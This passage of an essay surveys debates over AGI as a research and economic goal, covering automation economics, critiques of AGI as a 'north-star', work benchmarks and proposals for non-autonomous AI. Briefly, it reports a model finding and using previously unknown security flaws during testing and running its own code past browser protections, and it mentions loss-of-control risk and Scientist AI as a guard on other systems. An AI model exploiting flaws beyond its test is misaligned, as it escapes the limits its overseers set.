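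In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu also estimated how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Based on two experiments, he estimated that AI would cut labour costs in these tasks by 27 per cent, or about 14.4 per cent of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

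If that applied to the whole world, revenue could not reach the $1.5 trillion that investors need. Saving 27 per cent of the labour cost on 4.6 per cent of tasks would be worth about $0.7 trillion a year, and customers won't pay more for AI than it saves them. But Acemoglu took his savings estimate from experiments with early assistants, which people used for writing and answering customers. Agents can now finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his estimates of the share of tasks and the saving on each are probably both too low. His method is sound, and it would show a very large gain if AI could do half of all tasks for almost nothing.

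Brynjolfsson has helped produce some of the best evidence that augmentation works. With Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, he studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers then resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. But the assistant had learned from the best workers' conversations, and the same recordings could help train a system that answers customers by itself. A company can start by helping its workers with AI and later use the recordings to replace them, so a choice of augmentation over automation may not last as long as Brynjolfsson hoped.

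### The case for automating everything

Mechanize's founders believe full automation is inevitable. They also want it, because they think it would bring immense abundance, including goods and services that nobody can yet imagine. They have a commercial interest, since Mechanize sells AI companies the simulated workplaces where agents practise, but their argument is serious.

In Brynjolfsson's story, Daedalus's machines could herd sheep but could not invent antibiotics, because they could do only what Greeks already did. A machine with every human mental ability could also do research and design new products. The story is therefore a good argument against stopping at the automation of existing tasks, but a weaker one against full automation, which would include inventing new tasks.

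The last few tasks to be automated might also be worth more than the first. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, its steps must be done in order, and machines do their share instantly. If machines do half the work, the project goes twice as fast. If they do 90 per cent, it goes ten times as fast, and if they do 99 per cent, a hundred times. Because the remaining human work limits the project's speed, the people doing it would be very valuable, and their wages could rise steeply until machines learned to do those tasks too. This is the best economic reason for wanting human-level AI instead of a collection of tools that leave gaps.

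Full automation could also speed up economic growth. If a country doubles its machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same, its output does not double, because there are too few people to use them. In a standard model where capital and labour each receive half of income, output rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 41 per cent. If machines can do the labour as well, doubling the machines doubles the output, and the owners can use the extra output to build still more machines. Growth could then be much faster than any country has known, although shortages of land, energy and materials would slow it at some point, as would laws and people's preference for human company.

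Erdil and Barnett used reasoning of this kind in 2025 to argue that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and less from automating research. If they are right, building only Özkural's adviser, which just answers scientific questions, would mean forgoing most of the benefit. Their argument is stronger about total output than about welfare. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to measured output but be worth more to most families than a cheaper kitchen.

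None of this helps people who live on their wages. Besiroglu replied to that objection that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare, so they could be better off even if wages fell. That is true of people who own assets, but the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, so nearly everything they received would have to come from a government.

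Some supporters of full automation on the left start from that point. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for machines to do as much work as possible and for a basic income that would let everyone refuse the rest. They thought many jobs were not worth preserving, which Brynjolfsson's account tends to overlook. Someone who cleans offices at night may care more about the pay than about remaining indispensable. But their plan needed a strong political movement to win the basic income, and the Turing Trap is a reason to fear that such movements would weaken once employers no longer needed workers and strikes no longer hurt them.

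Oil gives some idea of what full automation might do, since it brings in a lot of money while employing few people. Norway already had a stable democracy and strong unions when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the income into a fund for the whole population. Equatorial Guinea had a dictator when its oil boom began in the 1990s. It became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people remained poor. Two countries prove little, but they suggest that sharing the wealth from full automation would be much easier if a society arranged to do so while it still needed its workers.

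## The dispute over AGI as the aim of research (2022–2026)

A company may have a commercial reason to pursue AGI that a university researcher does not. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, academic and independent researchers began to argue about whether AGI should be the aim of their whole field. In the spring of 2023, the computer scientist Talia Ringer invited a large group to write a critique of the idea, and sixteen of them eventually signed *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field, and it argues that treating AGI as one makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

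Hayes and Ford had thought human-level AI would be a poor product. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focused instead on how aiming for it affects research before it is built.

### Six traps

They described six "traps", or obstacles to setting worthwhile goals, and argued that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They called the first the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they agree. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, put this example to three of the signatories. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, wondered what listeners thought Son was talking about. By OpenAI's definition he was promising machines that outperform people at most paid work,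 and by other definitions something quite different. The signatories' paper does not object to disputed words as such. Researchers also disagree about what fairness and privacy mean, but most of them know they do.

The second trap is "supercharging bad science". If a goal is vague enough, almost any result can count as progress towards it. In one of the paper's examples, researchers found that their model could link particular objects to a wider visual context, and called this evidence of imagination without checking whether it resembled the human ability. The paper also criticizes researchers for confusing exploring with testing. A team may try many things, find one that works and write it up as though they had predicted it. They can always add that the result is a step towards AGI, because no experiment could show that it isn't.

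In the third trap, presuming value-neutrality, people present a choice about values as a purely technical one. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formula, a machine earns a score in every environment that a computer could simulate, and its intelligence is the weighted sum of the scores:

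intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × score

*K* is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 digits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The formula contains no term for people or their purposes, but its weights determine which abilities matter. A hospital ward takes a very long program to describe, so being good at nursing would add almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter had mathematical reasons for preferring simple environments, but someone choosing a goal for a field might reasonably want different weights.

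The fourth trap is the goal lottery, in which luck or incentives determine what researchers pursue. The name comes from Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". Hooker argued in 2021 that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that happened to suit them had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think something similar happens when researchers compete for the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings them reputation and money, even when a high score is little evidence that the model will work well for anyone. They object to OpenAI's definition of AGI on the same ground, because it makes economic value the measure of success.

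Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut creates later "technical debt". By analogy, "generality debt" is the work that developers put off by calling a system general instead of deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general", among them performing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and handling data unlike anything in the training set. Mitchell complained to Hendrix that developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and then call the mixture general. They can't predict how such a model will behave on a particular job, because they haven't examined what it learned.

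The last trap, normalized exclusion, is that most of the people affected have no say in the goal. The paper cites the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to count AGI as achieved at $100 billion of profit. Two companies set that threshold for a technology that is supposed to benefit everyone. Other disciplines are also left out. Mitchell thought that developers who believe their system already covers medicine see no need to ask doctors. Because only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, they largely decide where the field goes.

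### What they want instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals much more specifically. A team might say, for instance, that it wants a program to read chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist, and say in advance how many missed tumours would count as failure. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and spread its computing power among them more evenly. Finally, more people should help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and those who will live with the results.

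The third recommendation raises political questions. Eryk Salvaggio, another signatory, advised policymakers to treat AGI as a proposal for organising society and to ask whether they would accept that proposal without the technology. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal go further and ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI.

If researchers still want one overarching aim, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". By the paper's own standards, this is its weakest proposal, because it is vaguer than AGI and involves at least as many disputed values. It could also produce an even stronger illusion of consensus, since nobody opposes it and Son would surely have said he was pursuing it. The paper replies that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. That is true of a wheelchair or an X-ray program, but those checks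 rely on the technology's specific goal, not on the overarching aim.

### How much of this is about AGI

Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but that the vague language around AGI makes them much worse. The same is true of most of the other traps.

| Trap | Where it arises without AGI | What AGI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Any broad aim, such as "trustworthy AI" | Very large investments that depend on the word |
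| Bad science | Any research with vague hypotheses | A claim of progress that no result can refute |
| Presumed value-neutrality | Any measure of something people prize, such as health | The prestige of the word "intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Any field with fashions and prizes | The hope of enormous profit |
| Generality debt | Any product with no fixed purpose | Generality as the aim itself |
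| Normalized exclusion | Any research that few can afford | A claim to cover everybody's work |

Only generality debt is mainly a problem with AGI, and a company could incur it by selling an all-purpose chatbot without aiming at human-level AI. The paper also claims that AGI aggravates these problems, and supports this with examples and earlier critiques. It doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it can't show how much better research without that aim is.

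Curing cancer, like building AGI, is a distant goal with a misleadingly simple name, since cancer is many diseases. The research is also expensive, subject to fashion and closed to most outsiders. Yet hardly anyone concludes that researchers should give it up, because they can break the goal into specific aims and nearly everyone agrees that reaching it would be good. Researchers can break AGI into specific aims too, but people don't agree that achieving it would be good. The third of the six traps is therefore the most serious for AGI, because researchers who treat their goal as a technical matter never have to say why anyone should want it.

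*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws on evolutionary biology to argue that researchers should not treat the value of general intelligence as axiomatic, and that research programmes and funding agencies should have to explain why it is valuable. It adds that the race to AGI rests on a questionable foundation if that value is uncertain. The demand for reasons is fair, and similar to the one Lighthill made of AI in 1972. The remark about the race is less convincing. A machine's intelligence could be useful to its owner even if intelligence does not help a species survive, and a company that expects to profit from AGI has a motive to race even if everyone else would be better off without it.

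### Whether a better definition would be enough

Someone could accept much of the criticism and still keep AGI as a goal by defining it properly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider this reply at length. They agree that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which separate how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do, avoid some of the confusion. They also admit they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

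They reject the reply for three reasons. AGI attracts people because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The word also has a cultural significance that no careful definition can remove, so anyone seeking money or power can associate it with a utopia or a catastrophe. They also think any unifying goal should be about people rather than technology.

The second reason is the best, because defining AGI precisely in a paper won't stop Son from using the word as he likes. The first reason applies only to making AGI the whole field's only goal. A pluralist who wants many goals should have no objection in principle to some researchers pursuing AGI.

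In October 2025, a group of more than thirty people tried to supply a better definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group used a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten areas, such as memory, reasoning, and reading and writing, and weighted them equally. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60 per cent.

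This definition avoids the first two traps fairly well. Anyone who disagrees can say which ability is missing or has the wrong weight, and a poor score can refute a claim of progress. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed it, still pointed out in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that developers can game benchmarks and that some of the weights are arbitrary. He preferred it to economic definitions because iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars in profit without being AGI.

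The signatories include Erik Brynjolfsson, who wants machines to augment workers, and Yoshua Bengio, who thinks AGI could lead to human extinction. They can agree on a definition of AGI and still disagree with the companies about whether to build it.

In 2026 *Nature* published an article by E. K. Chen and three colleagues arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that we credit people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than language models now provide. Mitchell had predicted a year earlier that somebody would declare AGI achieved, though she expected it from organisations with money at stake. If Chen and colleagues are right, the companies are still racing towards a goal they have already reached. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions "political instruments" and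 recommends treating AGI as a disputed area of research into how general and adaptable systems can become, instead of a milestone that the winning company can announce.

### The case for keeping the goal

One practical argument for pursuing AGI is that general methods have repeatedly outperformed specialised ones. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called this the "bitter lesson" of seventy years of AI research. Methods that used more computing power kept overtaking programs into which researchers had built their own knowledge of a subject. In 2023, for example, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5 per cent on a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. By the end of the year Microsoft researchers had reached 90.2 per cent on the same set with GPT-4, a general model, by improving only their prompts.

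A general model can also be cheaper than a collection of specialised ones. Suppose a company already has a general model, and a specialised model for one task would cost $2 million to build but save one cent per answer. The specialised model would pay for itself after 200 million answers. People request English-Spanish translation that often, but not answers about Latvian inheritance law. Specialised models therefore make sense for a few very common tasks or for those where accuracy is very valuable, while a general model is cheaper for thousands of rare ones. The saving from a general model shrinks as the remaining tasks become rarer and harder.

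Defenders of AGI also value it as a way to organise the field. A team that only wants a better X-ray program has little reason to study how a machine could keep learning after training, or remember what happened last week. Those gaps become obvious when researchers compare the machine with a person. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 had a similar effect, since its very broad aim brought together people working on language, learning and abstraction. But scientists can study these gaps without intending to build AGI, as McCarthy's defence of basic research implied.

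### What AI researchers say they want

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report by 24 researchers led by its president, Francesca Rossi (AAAI, 2025). The report included a survey of the wider community, which 475 people answered. About 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies, and just over half were in North America.

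The survey contrasted two priorities, designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and "the direct pursuit of AGI". *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the result as 77 per cent for the first and 23 per cent for the second. The options are not really opposites, so the result does not show that respondents opposed AGI by three to one. Someone who wants to build AGI that is safe enough to be worth having could readily choose the first. The wording also made it hard to choose the second without seeming to care less about risk.

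Other answers suggest that many respondents did not oppose the goal. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms exist, although 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the report's summary as saying that researchers favour responsible development "rather than a race toward AGI". Rossi told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that if AGI means replacing people, "AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it".

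The sample for the AGI questions may have been much smaller than 475, because respondents chose which of the report's seventeen themes to answer. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies. The chapter on ethics and safety gives percentages such as 58.75 and 71.88, which match 94 and 115 people out of 160. If about 150 people answered on AGI, the margin of error on the 77 per cent would be roughly seven percentage points instead of four. That would still leave a majority, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may differ from those who skip them.

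Most respondents (76 per cent) also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They answered before coding agents had become a large business, and some of the report's complaints about planning and reliability soon became outdated. The answers about hype are less dated, and they lend some support to the idea of a goal lottery. According to Gizmodo, 79 per cent said that public perceptions of AI did not match reality, and 74 per cent of those who thought this mismatch was hindering research said that hype was driving the direction of research. Rodney Brooks chaired that part of the report.

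A smaller survey, described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), put the question more clearly. It asked when we should build AGI and offered four answers: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares the answers with respondents' other beliefs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who would never build it gave 1.8. So part of the disagreement about the goal is about whether people could control the result. Further research might settle that part, but no experiment will settle the rest, which concerns what people want.

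### Specialised systems as an alternative

Marcus believes that AGI could change the world, but thinks it is the wrong aim for now. In a New York Times essay, he urged the industry to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". His examples came from Google DeepMind and from Waymo, whose system is built only to drive cars. He argued that general language models make too many errors to be profitable, and cited an MIT study in which 95 per cent of companies that ran pilot projects found little or no return. He also cited a forecast that AI companies' revenue would fall $800 billion short by 2030.

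The main objection is that customers have since bought general models on a scale that is hard to explain if the models are useless. Many companies still see no effect on their profits, so Marcus may yet be right about the returns. But a failed pilot with a general model doesn't show that a specialised model would have succeeded, or that anyone would have built one for a company with an unusual problem.

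The best examples for his side come from science. AlphaFold solved a problem that was beyond any general model of its time. But it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out and published over half a century, and its makers could check every prediction against a measured answer. Few scientific problems come with such data, so a similar system can't be built for a historian, a sociologist, or a biologist whose question has no database behind it.

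Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose a way round this. They would replace one giant model with many small ones, each specialised in a single domain. Each would learn from training material generated from an explicit statement of expert knowledge, such as a map of medical facts and their relations or a formal language for proofs. A small general model would divide each request among the specialised ones. To evaluate a new drug, for example, it would send some questions to a biochemistry model and others to a legal one, then combine their answers. Only the models needed for a request would run, which would save a great deal of electricity and might let the whole system fit on a phone.

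The dispatcher is the difficult part. It has to identify what kind of problem it has received, including kinds that nobody foresaw, and detect when two expert models have misinterpreted each other. The lessons are also a problem where nobody has written the knowledge down. It is hard to imagine a map of facts that could teach a model when to leave a frail man alone in the bathroom. Even if these difficulties were overcome, the result would not really be an alternative to AGI. Belova and colleagues expect their society of models to approach the breadth of AGI and make a single giant model redundant, but if it did most of what people do with their minds, it would be human-level AI built from parts.

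Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network researcher and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is a confused goal because people are not general either. We think Magnus Carlsen plays chess brilliantly because we compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, with Elon Musk's support, had already objected in December 2025 that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the brain is extremely general, since in principle it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Both sides may be right, and an employer who wants a machine to do what people do need not care which side uses "general" correctly.

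Their main argument for specialisation uses the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of learning does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a machine sees three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a fourth. There are sixteen possible sequences of four digits, and any rule it uses will be right for exactly eight of them. It can do better only if some sequences are more common than others, as they are in the real world. Night follows day, and sentences have grammar, so one method can do well at a wide range of real tasks. The theorem rules out a machine that excels at every conceivable problem, which is much more than people can do or most AGI projects require.

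They also raise the more practical worry that tasks can compete within one model, so that training it to fold laundry may make it worse at folding proteins. But they note that some large models already send each input to specialised parts, which suggests a company can get many of the benefits of specialisation inside one general product.

LeCun also argues that language models will fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each word has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of avoiding such an error, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1 per cent chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never repair a mistake, whereas a coding agent can run its program, detect the failure and fix it.

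Goldfeder and colleagues want research to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn to do useful things they can't. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. This measure is better than a fixed list of tests, but the goal is more ambitious than most versions of AGI, so it needs at least as good a justification. The paper also leaves open what "useful" means.

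### Tools and advisers without autonomy

Other critics would keep much of AGI's ability but remove its independence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, proposed this in 2025. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, observes that the term AGI has grown more important without becoming better defined. Aguirre suggested reading its letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argued that the danger lies in combining all three at a high level. A self-driving car is autonomous and capable but can only drive. AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task and runs only when a scientist uses it. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can be general and capable without acting on its own. Aguirre would build such tools, but not a machine that combines all three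 qualities at a high level.

His division is clearer than most definitions of AGI, and keeping the three properties apart would preserve many of the benefits that founders promise. But autonomy is the easiest of the three to add afterwards. Anyone with a general and capable model can write a short program that carries out the model's answer, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. Claude Code began much this way. If a developer aims only at tools, users or competitors may still combine all three.

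Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to design AI without autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, focuses on losing control of AI because that could end in human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. The paper proposes building "Scientist AI" instead, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories to explain observations and estimate each theory's probability. Another would answer questions using all the theories.

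Suppose the system considers two theories about a new drug. The first has a probability of 70 per cent and implies a 1 per cent risk of liver damage, and the second has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 20 per cent risk. The system would calculate 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 and answer that the risk is 6.7 per cent, rather than report only the figure from the more probable theory. Bengio and colleagues also hope to use the system as a guard on other AI systems. It would block any action whose risk of some harm exceeded a limit set by people, such as 5 per cent.

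Scientist AI is a much more developed version of the adviser that Özkural described to Kruel, and it has the same problem. A user could ask which action is most likely to make a company richer, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. The system would have no goals of its own, but together with its user it would behave like an agent that did. Its builders could refuse to answer such questions, but they could not stop someone else from copying the design and answering them. It is also uncertain whether anyone can estimate probabilities over enough theories to make the system competitive with ordinary agents. A machine that could explain almost anything would have to be about as general and capable as AGI, so Scientist AI would be almost as hard to build, even though it would lack AGI's autonomy.

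## How much human work machines can do (2023–2026)

The people who argued over AGI as a research goal mostly assumed that nobody had reached it yet. By 2026 some researchers and companies thought it had been reached. Nilsson's employment test is one way to check. It measures progress by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nobody seems to have run it on a full list of occupations, but several groups have run similar tests on work done on computers.

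### Occupations, workers or wages

In a hypothetical economy with ten occupations and 100 workers, machines can do eight highly specialised occupations that together employ only 20 people. The machines score 80 per cent if each occupation counts equally and 20 per cent if each worker does. If the 20 specialists earn $100,000 a year each and the other 80 workers earn $40,000, the specialists receive $2 million of the $5.2 million in total wages, so the machines score 38 per cent by wages.

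A government worried about unemployment would count workers, while an investor would count wages. Counting occupations better measures how general the machines are, which is closer to what researchers mean by human-level AI. None of these counts includes unpaid work, such as looking after a parent.

Anyone who wants to measure progress with the score also has to fix the list of jobs in one year and keep using it. If employers replaced all 20 specialists with machines, and the specialists found work in the other two occupations, machines could do none of the jobs that people still held. The score by workers would fall from 20 per cent to zero, although the machines were as good as before.

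### Three tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test built for OpenAI from tasks in 44 mostly digital occupations, such as law and accounting. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, tested AI agents on complete freelance projects that clients might buy online. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was designed to cover longer jobs in more fields and to check the results automatically.

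| Test | Tasks | Who or what judges | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | Experts in the same occupation | 47.6% (October 2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Trained human evaluators | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 in 55 fields | Automatic checks | Under 10% on the hardest tier (June 2026) | About 64.5% overall (November 2026) |

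For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts compared a person's work with a model's without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison. The percentages show how often they rated the model's work at least as good as the person's. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so the score partly reflects taste.

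GDPval also shows how much the weighting matters in a real economy. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages for 831 American occupations and chose 44 with high totals for the test. Workers in those 44 earn about $3 trillion a year, out of the roughly $10.5 trillion that American employers pay in wages. A machine that could do all 44 occupations and no others would score about 5 per cent by occupation and 29 per cent by wages.

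The latest GDPval figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which gives 84.9 per cent for that model and 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The score does not mean that GPT-5.5 could do 85 per cent of anyone's job, because each task came with all the background the model needed, and the researchers left out work that depends on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. When they supplied less background, the models did worse. Few managers write instructions as clear as those in GDPval, whose graders rated 89 per cent of the public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a newer test that includes healthcare and finance work.

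Companies have since begun to report a version of GDPval that rates models against one another, as chess players are rated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports 1,760 points for Claude Fable 5 and 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, the higher-rated model would win about 52 per cent of their contests. Such ratings can keep rising long after models have overtaken people, but an employer can't tell from them whether either model could replace someone.

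### Why the Remote Labor Index is so much lower

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on 84.9 per cent of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Human graders judged the work in both cases, and the results are only a few months apart.

Mazeika and colleagues bought most of their projects, already completed, from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the finished job, with no partial credit.

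The best agent in October 2025 completed six projects out of 240. Import AI (2026) reported a large jump the following July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models since.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between the two tests partly to the instructions, since freelancers' clients describe what they want much less fully. The kind of work also matters, because many of the freelance projects require software for 3D design, video or sound, and AI models are worse at using such software than at writing reports. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator.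 The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no textures.

An automated judge would probably have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older AI models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the score human evaluators gave. To check a 3D model, a judge has to open it in the right program and look around, and AI judges are bad at that for the same reason AI workers are.

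Projects that took people longer were not harder for the AI. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at jobs a skilled professional can do quickly, such as writing down the notes of a recorded piece of music. The length of the tasks a model can finish is therefore not a good measure of its ability at freelance work in general, though people often use it for programming.

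Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much money an AI would have earned. The projects cost $144,000 in total and the median project cost $200, so an AI that completed only the cheaper half would score 50 per cent by project but earn at most about a sixth of the money.

### Longer work and automatic checks

For Agents' Last Exam, more than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. A program compares the AI's output with the expert's, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Sun and colleagues therefore had to reject tasks without a checkable answer, although employers pay for a lot of such work. An agent might have to reproduce an existing computer game exactly, for example, but would never have to design a new one that people would enjoy.

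In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 59.3 per cent for that model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), its successor scored 5.2 points higher in November, which would put it at about 64.5 per cent.

These figures are probably not the share of jobs that the models finished. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 46.9 per cent overall, but Sun and colleagues reported that an agent using the same model scored below 50 per cent on the easiest tasks and under 10 per cent on the hardest. Both results can be right if OpenAI's figure includes credit for partly finished work. Scores also depend on the set-up. OpenAI reported 40.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July and 48.7 per cent for the same model in September.

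Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a test of 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a whole profession.

AI's improvement seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mainly gets gradually better at most tasks, rather than suddenly mastering a few at a time. If that continues, office workers should get some warning before a machine can do most of their work, but few office jobs would be unaffected. The results are preliminary and apply only to tasks a language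 model could attempt.

### Scoring the mind instead of the job

Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models on ten equally weighted mental abilities instead of on jobs. Their highest score, for GPT-5, dates from 2025. Several generations of models have followed, so the score is weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

The method has a weakness that newer models don't remove. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that many models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and that this could lower their total by only 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because excellent performance in one area can hide a complete absence of ability in another. A machine with nine perfect scores and one zero has an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) of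 zero.

Neither result is obviously right. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests, so a score of zero for general intelligence would be absurd. But he couldn't live independently, and no employer would have given him a job he had to learn.

Developers have since given models substitutes for memory. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes as it works and search what it read earlier. Reynolds calls such methods a way to "fake persistence". People rely on notes too, but they also get better at a job by doing it, and notes provide only some of that improvement.

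### Mathematics, software and security

AI has advanced furthest in fields where someone can check an answer reliably. Mathematicians had known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had helped lower it to 186. The model also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years. Much bigger results followed, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that used AI.

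In software, Astra completed 74 per cent of DeepSWE, a test of long engineering tasks in real code. It also found and used two previously unknown security flaws while OpenAI was testing it on known ones. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 100 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On flaws from the previous three months, which were less likely to have been in its training data, Astra scored 39 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. Experts who tested Astra with its safeguards off found that it could use unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers specially protected against attack.

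These achievements are superhuman or close to it, but they would hardly change the result of an employment test that counts workers. The United States employs only a couple of thousand mathematicians outside teaching, but more than four million home health and personal care aides. The home robots on sale still depend on human operators and can't lift anyone out of bed. The proofs are very strong evidence that human-level AI has arrived if the term means a machine that can do what the cleverest people do, but much weaker evidence that machines can do what most people are paid to do.

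### Layoffs attributed to AI

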